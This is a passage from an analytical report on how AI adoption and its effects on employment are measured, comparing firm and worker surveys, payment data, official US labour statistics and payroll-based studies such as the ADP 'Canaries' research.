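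Weighting matters less in the real data than in this example. Weighting by employment raises the Census rate from 18 to 32 percent, which closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap with the executives' 78 percent. On these figures, most of the gap between the two business surveys has other causes, although Allen thinks the makeup of the samples and the choice of unit are probably the biggest reason the surveys differ.

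Counting every firm equally lowers the executive survey's US rate only from 78 to 69 percent, which does not close the gap with the other sources either. The rate stays high because the sample contains so many large firms. Companies with 250 or more employees make up 27 percent of the sample but less than 1 percent of US firms.

### Firms and workers as units

A firm can count as a user if a single employee uses AI, so the share of workers who use it cannot be higher than the share who work at firms where somebody does. The worker and executive surveys are consistent with this limit. In November 2025, 41 percent of workers used generative AI, and firms employing 54 percent of workers used large language models.

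The Census figures fail this test, since 41 percent is more than 32 percent. Part of the gap may arise because the Census question covers only the past two weeks, and some of the 41 percent may use AI less often than that. But 35 percent of workers had used generative AI in the previous week, which is still more than 32 percent. The worker survey also includes government employees, whom the Census survey leaves out, and this may explain some of the remaining difference. If it doesn't explain all of it, either people who answer for their firms overlook some AI use, or the worker survey overstates it.

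### Wording and what counts as use

The Atlanta Fed survey covers seven categories of technology. Counting only text generation with large language models lowers the executives' rate from 78 to 54 percent, so 24 points of the 60-point gap come from firms that reported only other technologies, such as robotics. Some of those technologies also count as AI in the Census survey, but a manager answering one general question might not think of a machine-learning tool without a list as a reminder.

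European data provide some evidence that lists have this effect. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates a survey in 32 countries that presents firms with eight AI technologies and counts a firm that uses any of them for any business purpose. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) found that this rate was on average five times the rate for production alone. The paper applied the European pattern to the 7 percent of US firms that used AI in production in early 2025 and predicted that 34 percent used it for any purpose. When the Census Bureau broadened its question that November, 17 percent of firms reported using AI. The paper suggests that much of the remaining difference comes from asking one general question instead of presenting a list. Another possibility is that US firms don't follow the European pattern.

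Surveys also differ in how often someone must use AI to count as a user, and their results are closer when the threshold is strict. In late 2025, Gallup's overall rate was about five percentage points higher than the Real-Time Population Survey's, but the share of workers using AI daily was 12 percent in both. In Gallup's survey, 26 percent used it at least a few times a week. People probably find it easier to say whether they use AI every day than to decide whether occasional use counts.

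### Who answers, and what they know

Executives may be poor guides to how much their staff use AI, because they use it more than most people. More than two thirds of executives in the four-country survey used AI themselves in a typical week. In the Real-Time Population Survey, Bick and colleagues found that 62 percent of managers used generative AI in late 2025 and 72 percent in May 2026, far above the rates for all workers. However, a chief executive is more likely to know about a company-wide system than the person who fills in a Census form.

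The choice of respondents can produce a figure even higher than 78 percent. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, described in *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI. The survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, and 36 percent of them worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

Employees can also use AI without approval. In Gallup's second-quarter survey, 52 percent of workers said they used AI, but only 47 percent said their organisation had adopted it, and one in five did not know. Allen doubts that unapproved use still explains much of the gap between surveys, because executives already report high adoption. This argument does not apply to the Census survey, where the people answering for firms report much less use than workers do.

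Payment records and surveys can both miss AI built into other software. If a firm's accounting software adds an AI assistant, the firm may not pay an AI company, in which case it would not appear in Ramp's index. The worker survey partly avoids confusion over such features by asking about generative AI and citing ChatGPT and similar products as examples, but this leaves out other kinds of AI.

The pressure on survey respondents has probably reversed. Allen suggests that when ChatGPT was new, employees and firms may have hidden their use because companies were worried about security. Now senior leaders may feel they should report using AI to show that they are making their firms efficient. If so, part of the growth in survey rates comes from people becoming more willing to report AI use. Nobody has measured how large this effect is. Ramp's payment records avoid it because they show what a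 firm bought, regardless of what its managers are willing to report.

### Hours, time saved and spending

The worker surveys also measure how intensively people use AI. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of work hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent between late 2024 and May 2026. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that the share of all work hours saved rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent. Workers therefore saved about 20 minutes for each hour in which they used AI.

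Nearly all the recent growth in time saved with generative AI came from an increase in users. In November 2024, 26 percent of workers had used it in the past week. Assuming they worked average hours, they saved about 5.4 percent of their work time. By May 2026, 39 percent had done so, and they saved about 5.5 percent, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. The FRED Blog concludes that existing users are relying on AI more heavily, but these figures give little support for that.

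However, the survey might not detect heavier use. To measure time saved, the researchers ask people who used AI in the past week how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. The highest answer is "more than 4" hours, so a programmer whose AI agents did a month's work in a week would choose the same answer as someone who saved five hours. Respondents also have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI, and they may guess badly.

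Executives in the four-country survey also reported using AI lightly, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Kemp (2026) reports in Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, while most see no change in collaboration or mental effort.

Since August 2025, the Real-Time Population Survey has measured AI use by task. Respondents see the ten most important tasks for their occupation and mark which ones they do and which ones they regularly use AI for. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes this use as widespread but shallow. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but the share of workers using it exceeds half for fewer than 3 percent of tasks and exceeds 70 percent for none.

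Bick and colleagues also tested exposure scores against these results. The scores explained between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in AI use across occupations, depending on the score. One score predicted that 61 percent of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 17 percent did, perhaps because they handle confidential records.

Spending on AI varies far more between firms than the hours in these surveys suggest. In October 2026, the median Ramp customer that paid for AI spent $16.32 per employee, while the top 1 percent of firms spent a median of $10,200. Kharazian reports that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic, so a sharp rise in AI use among a few hundred firms could matter greatly without changing the adoption rate.

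In June 2026, Ramp announced in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* that it would shift its focus to the intensity of AI use because, it said, the share of businesses using AI was rapidly approaching 100 percent. Its own index of that share was still below 56 percent that summer and had risen by only about a percentage point a month. Ramp also changed its method in June to record large companies' spending more fully, so figures from before and after the change may not be directly comparable.

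Spending can understate growth in use when prices fall. AI companies charge for much of their business by the token, a short fragment of text. Ramp customers that track their tokens through its software used 37 percent more of them in the week ending 23 October 2026 than in the week ending 25 September, but spent only 9 percent more on them.

Token records may also show whether AI is working without people. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that businesses' token use falls sharply at weekends, much as their card spending does, and that weekend use is not rising over time. Stevens concludes that people still direct most AI use. This is reasonable evidence against large numbers of agents working around the clock, but agents that answer customers' questions would also be less active at weekends if customers asked fewer questions then, even if no employee supervised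 them.

### Surveys outside the United States

Worker surveys find more AI use in the United States than in Europe, but the firm surveys seemed to find the opposite. The St. Louis Fed's economists attribute the reversal to the wording of the old Census question, which asked about the use of AI in production. In the European survey, only 21 percent of firms that used AI used it in production, while 35 percent used it in marketing and sales, so such a question would have missed most of them.

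Eurostat's survey covers more countries and has a longer history than the American surveys, but it is annual and leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees. If AI use surged just after firms had replied, the survey would not record it for about a year.

The UK government also runs an annual survey, which began in 2025. For the second round, interviewers completed 3,503 telephone interviews with businesses between 7 January and 21 April 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). They asked what share of staff used AI, how often staff used it and how much the business spent on it. Researchers then held longer conversations with 50 of the businesses. The department published the results as its *AI adoption survey 2026* on 29 October, when the newest answers were six months old and the oldest were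 almost ten months old.

The Office for National Statistics, the UK's statistics agency, has used a faster survey, the Business Insights and Conditions Survey, to ask firms about AI. It launched the survey in 2020 on a fortnightly schedule. Like the Census Bureau's survey, it is voluntary and short, so it is better suited to measuring the adoption rate often than to asking detailed questions about how firms use AI.

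## Official employment statistics

None of the US government's main regular employment series includes a question about AI, so researchers usually combine the data with AI exposure scores. The series that come out quickly have small samples or do not record occupations, and most of the detailed ones come out many months later.

### The two monthly surveys

On 4 December 2026, BLS reported that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, while the unemployment rate fell by 0.1 percentage points to 4.0 percent. Forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000 jobs, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The two figures seem to conflict partly because they come from different surveys.

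The unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), or household survey, which the Census Bureau conducts for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Each month, interviewers ask people in about 60,000 sampled households about their work in the week that includes the 12th. The BLS's *Employment Situation Technical Note* defines people as employed if they did any paid work that week, and as unemployed if they had no work, were available for it and had actively looked for it in the previous four weeks. Everyone else is outside the labour force.

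These definitions affect how job losses from AI would appear in the statistics. A translator who loses her job and finds five hours of freelance work a week still counts as employed. If she finds nothing and stops looking, she leaves the labour force, which lowers the unemployment rate. If 5 people in a labour force of 100 are unemployed and one of them stops looking, the rate falls from 5.0 to 4.0 percent, although nobody has found a job.

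Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year. One economist he quotes sees this as a sign of strength, because most people who want to work already have jobs and employers have few others to hire. Weak demand for workers could also lead people to give up looking for work, and the headline figures don't show which explanation is right.

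The jobs figure comes from the Current Employment Statistics survey (CES), the payroll survey of employers. CES counts jobs, so a person with two jobs counts twice, and it leaves out the self-employed. The translator who turned to freelancing would disappear from the payroll count but stay in the household survey's count of employed people. CES measures monthly changes much more precisely than the household survey does. Its 90 percent margin of error is 122,000 jobs, so the November figure is consistent with anything from a loss of 128,000 to a gain of 116,000. The margin for the household survey's count of employed people is about 600,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Comparing employment from the BLS household and payroll surveys*.

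CES also has far more detail on industries. In November manufacturing added 13,000 jobs, which Rainey attributes partly to investment in AI, and construction added 8,000. CES can therefore record some of the jobs that AI creates in building data centres and making equipment for them. If accounting firms hired fewer junior staff because of AI, CES might record slower job growth in accounting, but it would not show that the slowdown was among junior staff.

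### The other series

| Series | What it records | Frequency | Approximate publication lag | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment claims | Applications for unemployment insurance | Weekly | 5 days | No |
| CPS | People in work, unemployed or outside the labour force | Monthly | 3 weeks | Yes |
| CES | Jobs, hours and pay | Monthly | 3 weeks | No |
| JOLTS | Job openings, hires and departures | Monthly | 5 weeks | No |
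| QCEW | Nearly all jobs and wages | Quarterly | 5 to 6 months | No |
| QWI | Hires, departures and pay by age, sex and education | Quarterly | 9 months or more | No |
| OEWS | Jobs and wages by occupation | Annual | 11 months | Yes |

Weekly unemployment claims are the fastest official employment statistic. Each Thursday, the Department of Labor publishes the number of new claims for the week that ended the previous Saturday. The figure counts actual applications, so it has no sampling error. However, new graduates, self-employed people and people who resign usually cannot claim. If AI mainly led firms to hire fewer graduates, claims could stay low.

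Slower hiring would be easier to see in the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), which separates hires, resignations and layoffs. If a firm with 1,000 staff loses 30 people a month but hires only 20 instead of its usual 30, it will shrink by about a tenth within a year without laying anyone off. But JOLTS samples only about 21,000 workplaces, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Its response rate fell from 68 percent in 2014 to about 33 percent a decade later, according to the American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*.

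The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) uses unemployment-insurance filings to count about 97 percent of jobs, by industry and county. BLS uses it to correct the payroll survey. The Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) come from the same state insurance systems, but use records of individual workers, which the Bureau links to their age, sex and education. The QWI can show, for example, whether software companies are hiring fewer people aged 22 to 24, but not whether they are hiring fewer programmers or fewer sales staff in that age group.

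The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) cover hundreds of occupations within industries and local areas. Goldschlag notes that BLS did not publish the statistics for 2024 until April 2025. A sudden change in the mix of occupations would also appear in the figures only gradually, because each edition combines survey replies from three years to get a large enough sample.

Only the CPS is both quick and detailed enough to distinguish programmers from salespeople, but its sample is small. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) says the sample is the same size as in 1981, although the population has grown by 61 percent. Each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 twenty years ago. A net change of fewer than 50 replies could therefore move the national unemployment rate by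 0.1 percentage points.

The survey is of little use for small groups. If an occupation had 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25, about 100 of them would be in the sample. Chance alone would typically move that number by about ten (the square root of 100), so a 10 percent fall in their employment would be hard to distinguish from noise. Averaging several months helps, but less than it would if the Bureau interviewed new households each month instead of returning to the same ones. This is why much of the research on young workers uses payroll companies' records.

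### What researchers find when they add exposure scores

To add exposure scores to CPS data, researchers match each respondent's occupation code to the corresponding occupations in O\*NET, averaging the scores if a code matches several occupations. They then usually rank workers by exposure, divide them into groups and compare how each group's employment has changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

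The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Jobs* (2025) divided workers into five groups by their exposure to AI. Between 2022 and early 2025, the unemployment rate of the most exposed fifth rose by 0.30 percentage points, but the rate for the least exposed fifth rose more. This is evidence against large job losses from AI in that period. However, the most exposed workers have more education on average, so anything else that hurt less educated workers could have hidden an effect of AI.

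Dominski and Lee (2025) reached a less reassuring conclusion with the same survey. They had AI models, including ChatGPT and Claude, assess what AI could do in each occupation, and updated the scores as the models improved so that they could relate changes in exposure to changes in employment and hours. According to Goldschlag's review, they found lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter working hours where exposure was greater. The two studies use different scores and make different comparisons, so both may be correct.

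The way the CPS records occupations may also hide some of AI's effect. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. A programmer who loses her job and becomes a delivery driver counts as a driver, and if she loses that job too, she counts as an unemployed driver. People looking for their first job have no recorded occupation, so comparisons by occupation leave out graduates who have not yet found one.

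Data on movements in and out of work can show changes that do not appear in the unemployment rate. If 1 percent of workers lose their jobs each month and 25 percent of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate settles at 1/(1 + 25), or 3.8 percent. If both rates fall by a fifth, to 0.8 and 20 percent, the unemployment rate stays at 3.8 percent, but the average search for work lengthens from four months to five.

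Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, measured these movements by combining CPS and JOLTS with data on AI exposure and adoption. Since large language models arrived, the rates at which workers found jobs and changed employers have fallen more for those with high exposure and adoption than for others. The activities within their existing jobs also changed noticeably more. These results suggest that exposed workers could face a harder job market even if few lose their jobs.

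Wages may also respond before employment does. The investment firm Apollo (2026) compared occupations with high and low AI exposure, as measured from logs of Claude use. It found slower wage growth in the highly exposed occupations but no detectable effect on their employment.

Evidence on young people is mixed too. *Class of 2026*, from the US think tank the Economic Policy Institute, found that unemployment had risen among young people both with and without degrees. Since graduates are more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, the institute concludes that AI does not appear to be driving the weakness. This is a reasonable objection to blaming AI for all of the weakness, but unemployment could have risen in the two groups for different reasons.

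### The government's own exposure categories

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published AI exposure categories for all 831 occupations in its employment projections. The categories combine five existing scores (*Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*). Three are estimates of what AI could do. One is based on survey respondents' judgements of whether ten AI applications relate to the abilities a job requires, and two are ratings of how much time a language model could save. The other two are based on records of how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

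The five scores have different scales, so BLS converts each to a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a lower score. It then takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two usage ranks. For example, an occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 and usage ranks of 0.70 and 0.60 would get 0.90 for theory and 0.65 for use. A clustering algorithm groups occupations with similar pairs of medians into four categories, from low to very high. Some scores do not cover every occupation, so BLS estimated 211 of the 4,155 ranks.

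Using five scores reduces the influence of any one of them, but they overlap. Both scores based on time savings use the method Eloundou and colleagues developed in 2023, and Anthropic's measure also depends on their ratings. A flaw in that method would therefore affect three of the five scores.

The theoretical scores assume AI capabilities from no later than mid-2023, so the categories may be badly out of date for occupations where AI agents have since become useful. The categories are also relative, so if AI became twice as useful in every occupation, every rank would stay the same. They can help researchers sort occupations into groups, but even yearly updates would not show how fast AI's overall capabilities were growing.

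The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published the categories alongside its projections for 2025 to 2035, and warns that the categories are not forecasts of employment. The projections assume that productivity and technology will advance much as they have in the past. The BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* acknowledges that AI might break this pattern, but says the agency adjusts for it only where the evidence is convincing. Most of these adjustments are in computing, the arts and media, business administration and law. The projections are therefore not evidence against an AI takeoff, because they assume there won't be one.

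### An index of occupational change

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, and the Brookings Institution, a think tank, used the Current Population Survey (CPS) to measure how much the mix of occupations had changed since November 2022. This measure does not require scores for each occupation's exposure to AI. The researchers reasoned that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, some occupations would lose a noticeable share of employment to others.

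The measure is a dissimilarity index, as Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* notes. If sᵢ(0) is the share of workers in occupation i at the start and sᵢ(t) is its share at a later date, the index is:

D = ½ × Σ |sᵢ(t) − sᵢ(0)|

The vertical bars mean that falls count as positive numbers, and Σ means adding up the results for all occupations. In an economy with only three occupations, the calculation might look like this:

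| Occupation | Share at the start | Later share | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | 40% | 35% | 5 points |
| Programmers | 10% | 9% | 1 point |
| Care workers | 50% | 56% | 6 points |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 12 points |

Half of 12 is 6, so the index is 6 percent. The formula halves the total because it counts each shift between occupations twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. The result is the smallest share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

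Thirty-three months after ChatGPT's release, the index stood at just under 5 percent, according to results published in October 2025. Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don’t Blame AI* describes this as the share of workers who had switched jobs, but the mix of jobs can change without anyone switching, for example if retiring clerks are not replaced and school leavers become care workers. The Yale researchers found that the mix was changing slightly faster than in earlier periods of new technology, and that the difference had begun before AI came into wide use. Built In gives about 6 percent for the spread of computers in the 1980s, which seems to conflict with this finding unless that figure covers a longer period.

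Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* presents the results as evidence of broad stability. The results make it unlikely that AI had caused mass displacement by the summer of 2025, when the 33-month study period ended. They don't cover the time since, including 2026, when business adoption sped up.

The index also responds weakly to large changes in small occupations. If programmers made up 1 percent of workers and half of them moved into other work, the index would rise by only half a percentage point. It would not change if firms replaced young programmers with older ones, or if every occupation lost a fifth of its jobs. Sampling error also pushes the index up, because two random samples from an unchanged economy would differ slightly in each occupation and the formula would add these differences together.

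### The study of exposed graduates

*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), a study by Census Bureau researchers, found much larger effects by following people from university. It assigned exposure scores to degree subjects instead of to people's current jobs. A subject's score is the average exposure of the occupations its recent graduates entered before large language models were widely available, weighted by how many graduates entered each. The data on graduates' occupations came from the American Community Survey, a large household survey. If 60 percent of a subject's graduates had gone into jobs with a score of 0.7 and the rest into jobs with a score of 0.2, the subject would score 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.50.

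This design avoids two problems with the usual comparisons. A graduate keeps the same score whether she becomes a programmer, takes a job in a shop or finds no work. Because the scores are based on earlier career patterns, graduates' responses to AI cannot change which subjects count as exposed.

*Graduating into Disruption*, a working paper the Census Bureau released in September 2026, used the Post-Secondary Employment Outcomes data, in which the Bureau matches university records to job records. It found that among the most exposed new graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and initial earnings fell by 13 percent. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors.

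These effects are large for the people concerned but could easily go undetected in the CPS. Suppose the most exposed subjects produce 500,000 graduates a year. A five-percentage-point fall in their employment rate would leave 25,000 more of them without work, or about seven people in the CPS sample. New graduates could therefore be seriously harmed even when studies find no effect on workers as a whole.

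The study's weakness is that exposed subjects differ from others in ways besides their exposure to AI. Computer science graduates, for example, may also have suffered because technology companies overhired during the pandemic. Fixing the scores in advance does not rule this out, since these graduates would have had high scores anyway. The records also cover only universities that share their data, and graduates who work for themselves or move abroad could appear to have no job.

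### Missing replies and a missing month

All the household survey results depend on people's willingness to answer. The survey's response rate fell from 87 percent in 2015 to 69 percent in 2025, according to *Federal Statistics* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The rate reached a recent low of 64 percent in November 2025, according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys*.

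Fewer replies make small changes harder to detect. Until April 2025, BLS required the household survey to detect a monthly change of 0.2 percentage points in the unemployment rate; the requirement is now 0.3 points. Fewer replies could also bias the results. The studies that GAO reviewed found little bias in the unemployment rate, but none of them covered the years after 2021, when most of the growth in generative AI took place. BLS has not released its assessments for the payroll survey.

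BLS corrects the payroll survey's job counts each year using tax records, which can change the estimates considerably. According to GAO, the estimate of job growth for July 2023 went from 187,000 at first to 157,000, then 236,000, then 184,000 and finally 148,000 in February 2025. The household survey has no such check on its employment figures. The Census Bureau updates the population estimates behind them each January, and BLS usually leaves earlier months unchanged, so the count of employed people can jump between December and January because of the update alone.

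Because of the federal shutdown in October and November 2025, interviewers for the household survey collected no data for October. BLS decided not to ask people afterwards what they had been doing in one particular week, so the unemployment series, which goes back to 1948, has no figure for that month. Employers could still look up their October payrolls, so BLS published a jobs figure later. The gap is worse for studies of how people move in and out of work. These compare the same people in successive months, so one missing month removes two comparisons, from September to October and from October to November.

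BLS and the Census Bureau plan to let households answer the survey behind the unemployment rate online from 2027, which could raise response rates and lower costs. But people may answer differently on a website than to an interviewer. To measure the difference, the agencies want to run the new survey alongside the old one for about 18 months, as part of a plan that would cost about $60 million a year. Without this overlap, nobody could tell whether a change in the unemployment rate came from the new method or from the economy.

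The agency has also come under political pressure. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, after a report put July's job growth at 73,000 and lowered the May and June figures by a combined 258,000 (NTD, *Trump Names Economist Brett Matsumoto to Head Bureau of Labor Statistics*). Mutikani (2026) reports that Trump accused her, without evidence, of manipulating the figures. Her successor, Brett Matsumoto, took office on 11 August 2026. At his confirmation hearing he said he did not believe anyone had fabricated the agency's data, according to the Miami Herald (2026).

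The loss of resources may matter more than the accusation. In Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses*, the economist Heidi Shierholz argues that whistleblowers would expose any meddling, but that public distrust and a lack of funds could do more lasting damage. The government also abolished three committees of outside experts that advised BLS. If AI caused a sudden fall in employment, the first estimates would probably need large downward revisions, like the one that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal.

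### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Counts of layoffs attributed to AI seem to measure its effect on jobs more directly. The best known comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs and records the reasons employers give when they announce cuts. In the first nine months of 2025 it linked 17,375 job cuts to AI, according to AllMind AI's *AI isn't really moving the job market compared to bigger economic factors*. It attributed 208,227 to economic conditions and 293,753 to the Trump administration's programme of government cuts. JOLTS recorded roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals a month that year, so the cuts linked to AI were equal to about 0.1 percent of the total.

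This count could overstate how much work AI has replaced. Employers may carry out announced cuts over several years or abandon them. A company may also cite AI to disguise weak sales. Another may cut staff to pay for data centres, in which case the cuts result from AI spending rather than from AI taking over the work.

The count could also be far too low. Employers seldom announce that they have stopped replacing people who leave, and they have no layoffs to report if AI lets them grow without hiring. Small firms rarely make public announcements. The count misses most losses at firms whose customers have switched to a competitor that uses AI. Even employers who try to report their reasons honestly may find it hard. Goldschlag points out that the longer a firm uses AI, the harder it becomes to separate AI's effect from the effects of other changes the firm made along with it.

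Legally required layoff notices are more reliable records of job losses, but they contain little information about causes. The federal WARN Act generally requires employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or plant closure, so the notices can appear before the losses show up in the payroll survey. They leave out most small employers and many smaller rounds of cuts, and federal law does not require employers to say whether AI was a reason. New York added a question about automation to its own form in 2025, but employers that expect bad publicity have an incentive to answer no.

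## Private payroll and job-posting data

ADP is the largest payroll processor in the United States, and its clients employ more than 26 million people. It records who works for each client and what they earn, and usually their job title and year of birth. Each pay run adds new records. ADP Research reported in 2024 that the country employed fewer software developers that January than in January 2018.

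Payroll records cover enough workers for researchers to study small groups. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses a sample of ADP's files that covers about 25,000 firms and 4.6 million workers. In November 2022, 7.4 percent of those workers, or about 340,000, were aged 22 to 25. The government's household survey would include about a hundred people from a group of that size.

ADP's payroll files lack job titles for about 30 percent of workers, and the pay figures researchers use leave out bonuses, shares and overtime. Researchers count anyone who disappears from a firm's payroll as a departure, whether they resigned or were laid off. Researchers also can't tell which firms use AI, because ADP removes the firms' identities before sharing the data.

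### ADP's monthly and weekly estimates

ADP publishes a monthly estimate of private-sector employment, usually two days before the government's jobs report. In October 2025 it added a weekly estimate, which averages four weeks of data and lags by about two weeks. ADP weights its clients' records so that they resemble private employers as a whole.

Unweighted payroll records can be badly misleading. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares unweighted ADP samples with official figures for November 2022 to June 2026. Private employment rose by 2.8 percent in the official figures. It fell by 3.7 percent in an ADP sample that let firms enter and leave, and rose by 6.3 percent in a sample of firms present throughout, perhaps because firms that survive tend to grow faster.

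### How the "Canaries" study works

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first released in August 2025, is the best-known study of AI and jobs to use payroll data. It covers full-time employees under 70 at firms with ADP records for every month since January 2021, or between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. Because the set of firms stays the same, a company's switch to ADP doesn't show up as new hiring.

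ADP's staff match more than 7,000 standard job titles to official occupation codes. Where a title is missing, the researchers fill it in from the same worker's earlier or later records. They rank occupations by the 2023 exposure scores and divide them into five groups with similar numbers of occupations but very different numbers of workers. According to the Stanford lab, the least exposed group had 6.4 percent of the sample's employment in November 2022 and the most exposed had 38.3 percent.

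The researchers also divide workers into six age bands, from 22–25 to 50 and over, and track each band's headcount in each exposure group from November 2022. By June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and risen by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' headcount in the most exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

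Total employment in the most exposed occupations still grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent across the sample. Young workers make up too small a share of the workforce for their job losses to change the total much.

The researchers found that the gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers for exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs were no more likely to leave than before, and base pay changed little. Employment declines were largest in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, and the researchers found no such pattern where people mostly use it as a collaborator.

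### The comparison within firms

Young people in exposed jobs may be concentrated in firms that were doing badly for reasons unrelated to AI. To allow for this, the researchers also compare exposure groups within the same firm in the same month. For each age band they estimate:

log E[y(f,q,t)] = α(f,q) + β(f,t) + γ(q,t)

In this equation, y is the number of workers at firm f in exposure group q in month t, and E means the expected value. The term α accounts for each group's usual size at that firm, and β for anything that affects all the firm's groups equally in that month. The remaining term, γ, is the change in an exposure group's size relative to the least exposed group.

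Suppose a hospital starts with 100 young billing clerks, who are highly exposed to AI, and 100 young care assistants, who are not. A year later it has 81 clerks and 90 assistants. The model attributes the 10 percent fall in assistants to conditions affecting the whole hospital. The same fall would have left 90 clerks, so the actual 81 is a relative decline of 10 percent. The method would not remove the effect of a non-AI shock that hit clerks in every hospital.

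### How the estimates changed

| Published | Data to | Comparison | Shortfall for exposed young workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | Within firms | 13% |
| November 2025 | Autumn 2025 | Within firms | 16% |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | Simple headcounts | 19% |

These three headline figures do not form a single series because the measure changed in 2026. On the simple measure, the shortfall was already 15 percent in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points, not six, over the next eleven months.

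The within-firm result has become weaker. In the August 2025 version, the relative decline in the most exposed group was 11.7 log points (one log point is roughly 1 percent). With the same rules for choosing firms, the decline in the data to June 2026 is 5.3 points, and a result that large would arise by chance about one time in four if there were no real difference. Looser rules give 6.8 points, which is statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute part of the change to better matching of job titles and exposure scores, and to filling in missing titles.

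The second most exposed group now shows a within-firm decline of 11 to 13 points, depending on the rules, which is larger than the decline for the most exposed group. If AI were the main cause and the exposure scores were accurate, the most exposed group should have fallen the most. The scores may be too crude to rank the top two groups correctly, but the result is still a reason for caution.

Filling in missing titles also affects the simple headcounts. In the most exposed group, the number of young workers fell by 8 percent without this step and by 12 percent with it.

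In a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen acknowledge that the decline in the within-firm comparison becomes significant only in 2024. They think earlier losses came at least partly from causes other than AI. The 19 percent figure is measured from November 2022, so it includes those losses.

The Stanford lab now updates the main results every month. Its October 2026 update found that the decline among exposed young workers was deepening, with faint signs of a similar pattern up to age 34. However, its figures suggest that the gap between the most and least exposed groups has recently widened more slowly. Since November 2022, employment of young women has fallen by 4.5 percent a year in the most exposed group and risen by 1.3 percent a year in the least exposed. Over the past year, it fell by 5.4 percent in the most exposed group and 3.6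 percent in the least exposed. For young men, the difference in growth between the groups narrowed from 5.2 to 4.2 percentage points. The least exposed group is small, so its growth rate may be erratic.

### Whether the result holds nationally

The ADP sample has few firms with fewer than ten employees and too many workers in occupations exposed to AI. To see whether this matters, the researchers compared it with the American Community Survey for 2022 to 2024. Among young workers in the ADP sample, employment grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed. In the government survey, the difference was 2.2 points, which was within the margin of error.

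The ADP sample and the government survey give similar results for professional services, information and finance, where the gap was 23.1 points in one and 21.3 in the other. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the ADP sample shows exposed occupations doing slightly worse and the government survey shows them doing far better. Part of the difference may come from the Census Bureau's changes to its population weights in 2024. The ADP result is therefore more reliable for white-collar industries than for the whole country, and applying the 19 percent figure to all young Americans would be a mistake.

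### Declines that began before ChatGPT

The main objection to blaming AI is that hiring for exposed jobs fell too early. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) examined 238 million US job advertisements and found that those for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. Almost half of the job losses that the November 2025 version of the "Canaries" study reported for young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not launch a version of ChatGPT with security assurances for businesses until that August. Both economists work for Google, which sells AI, but anyone with access to the same advertisements could check the dates.

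They also show how a general hiring freeze could look like a problem specific to the young. If an occupation has 100 workers at each age from 22 to 65, and employers hire and lay off nobody for a year, the 22-to-25 age band shrinks from 400 workers to 300, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The older bands stay the same size, because each gains as many workers from the band below as it loses to the band above.

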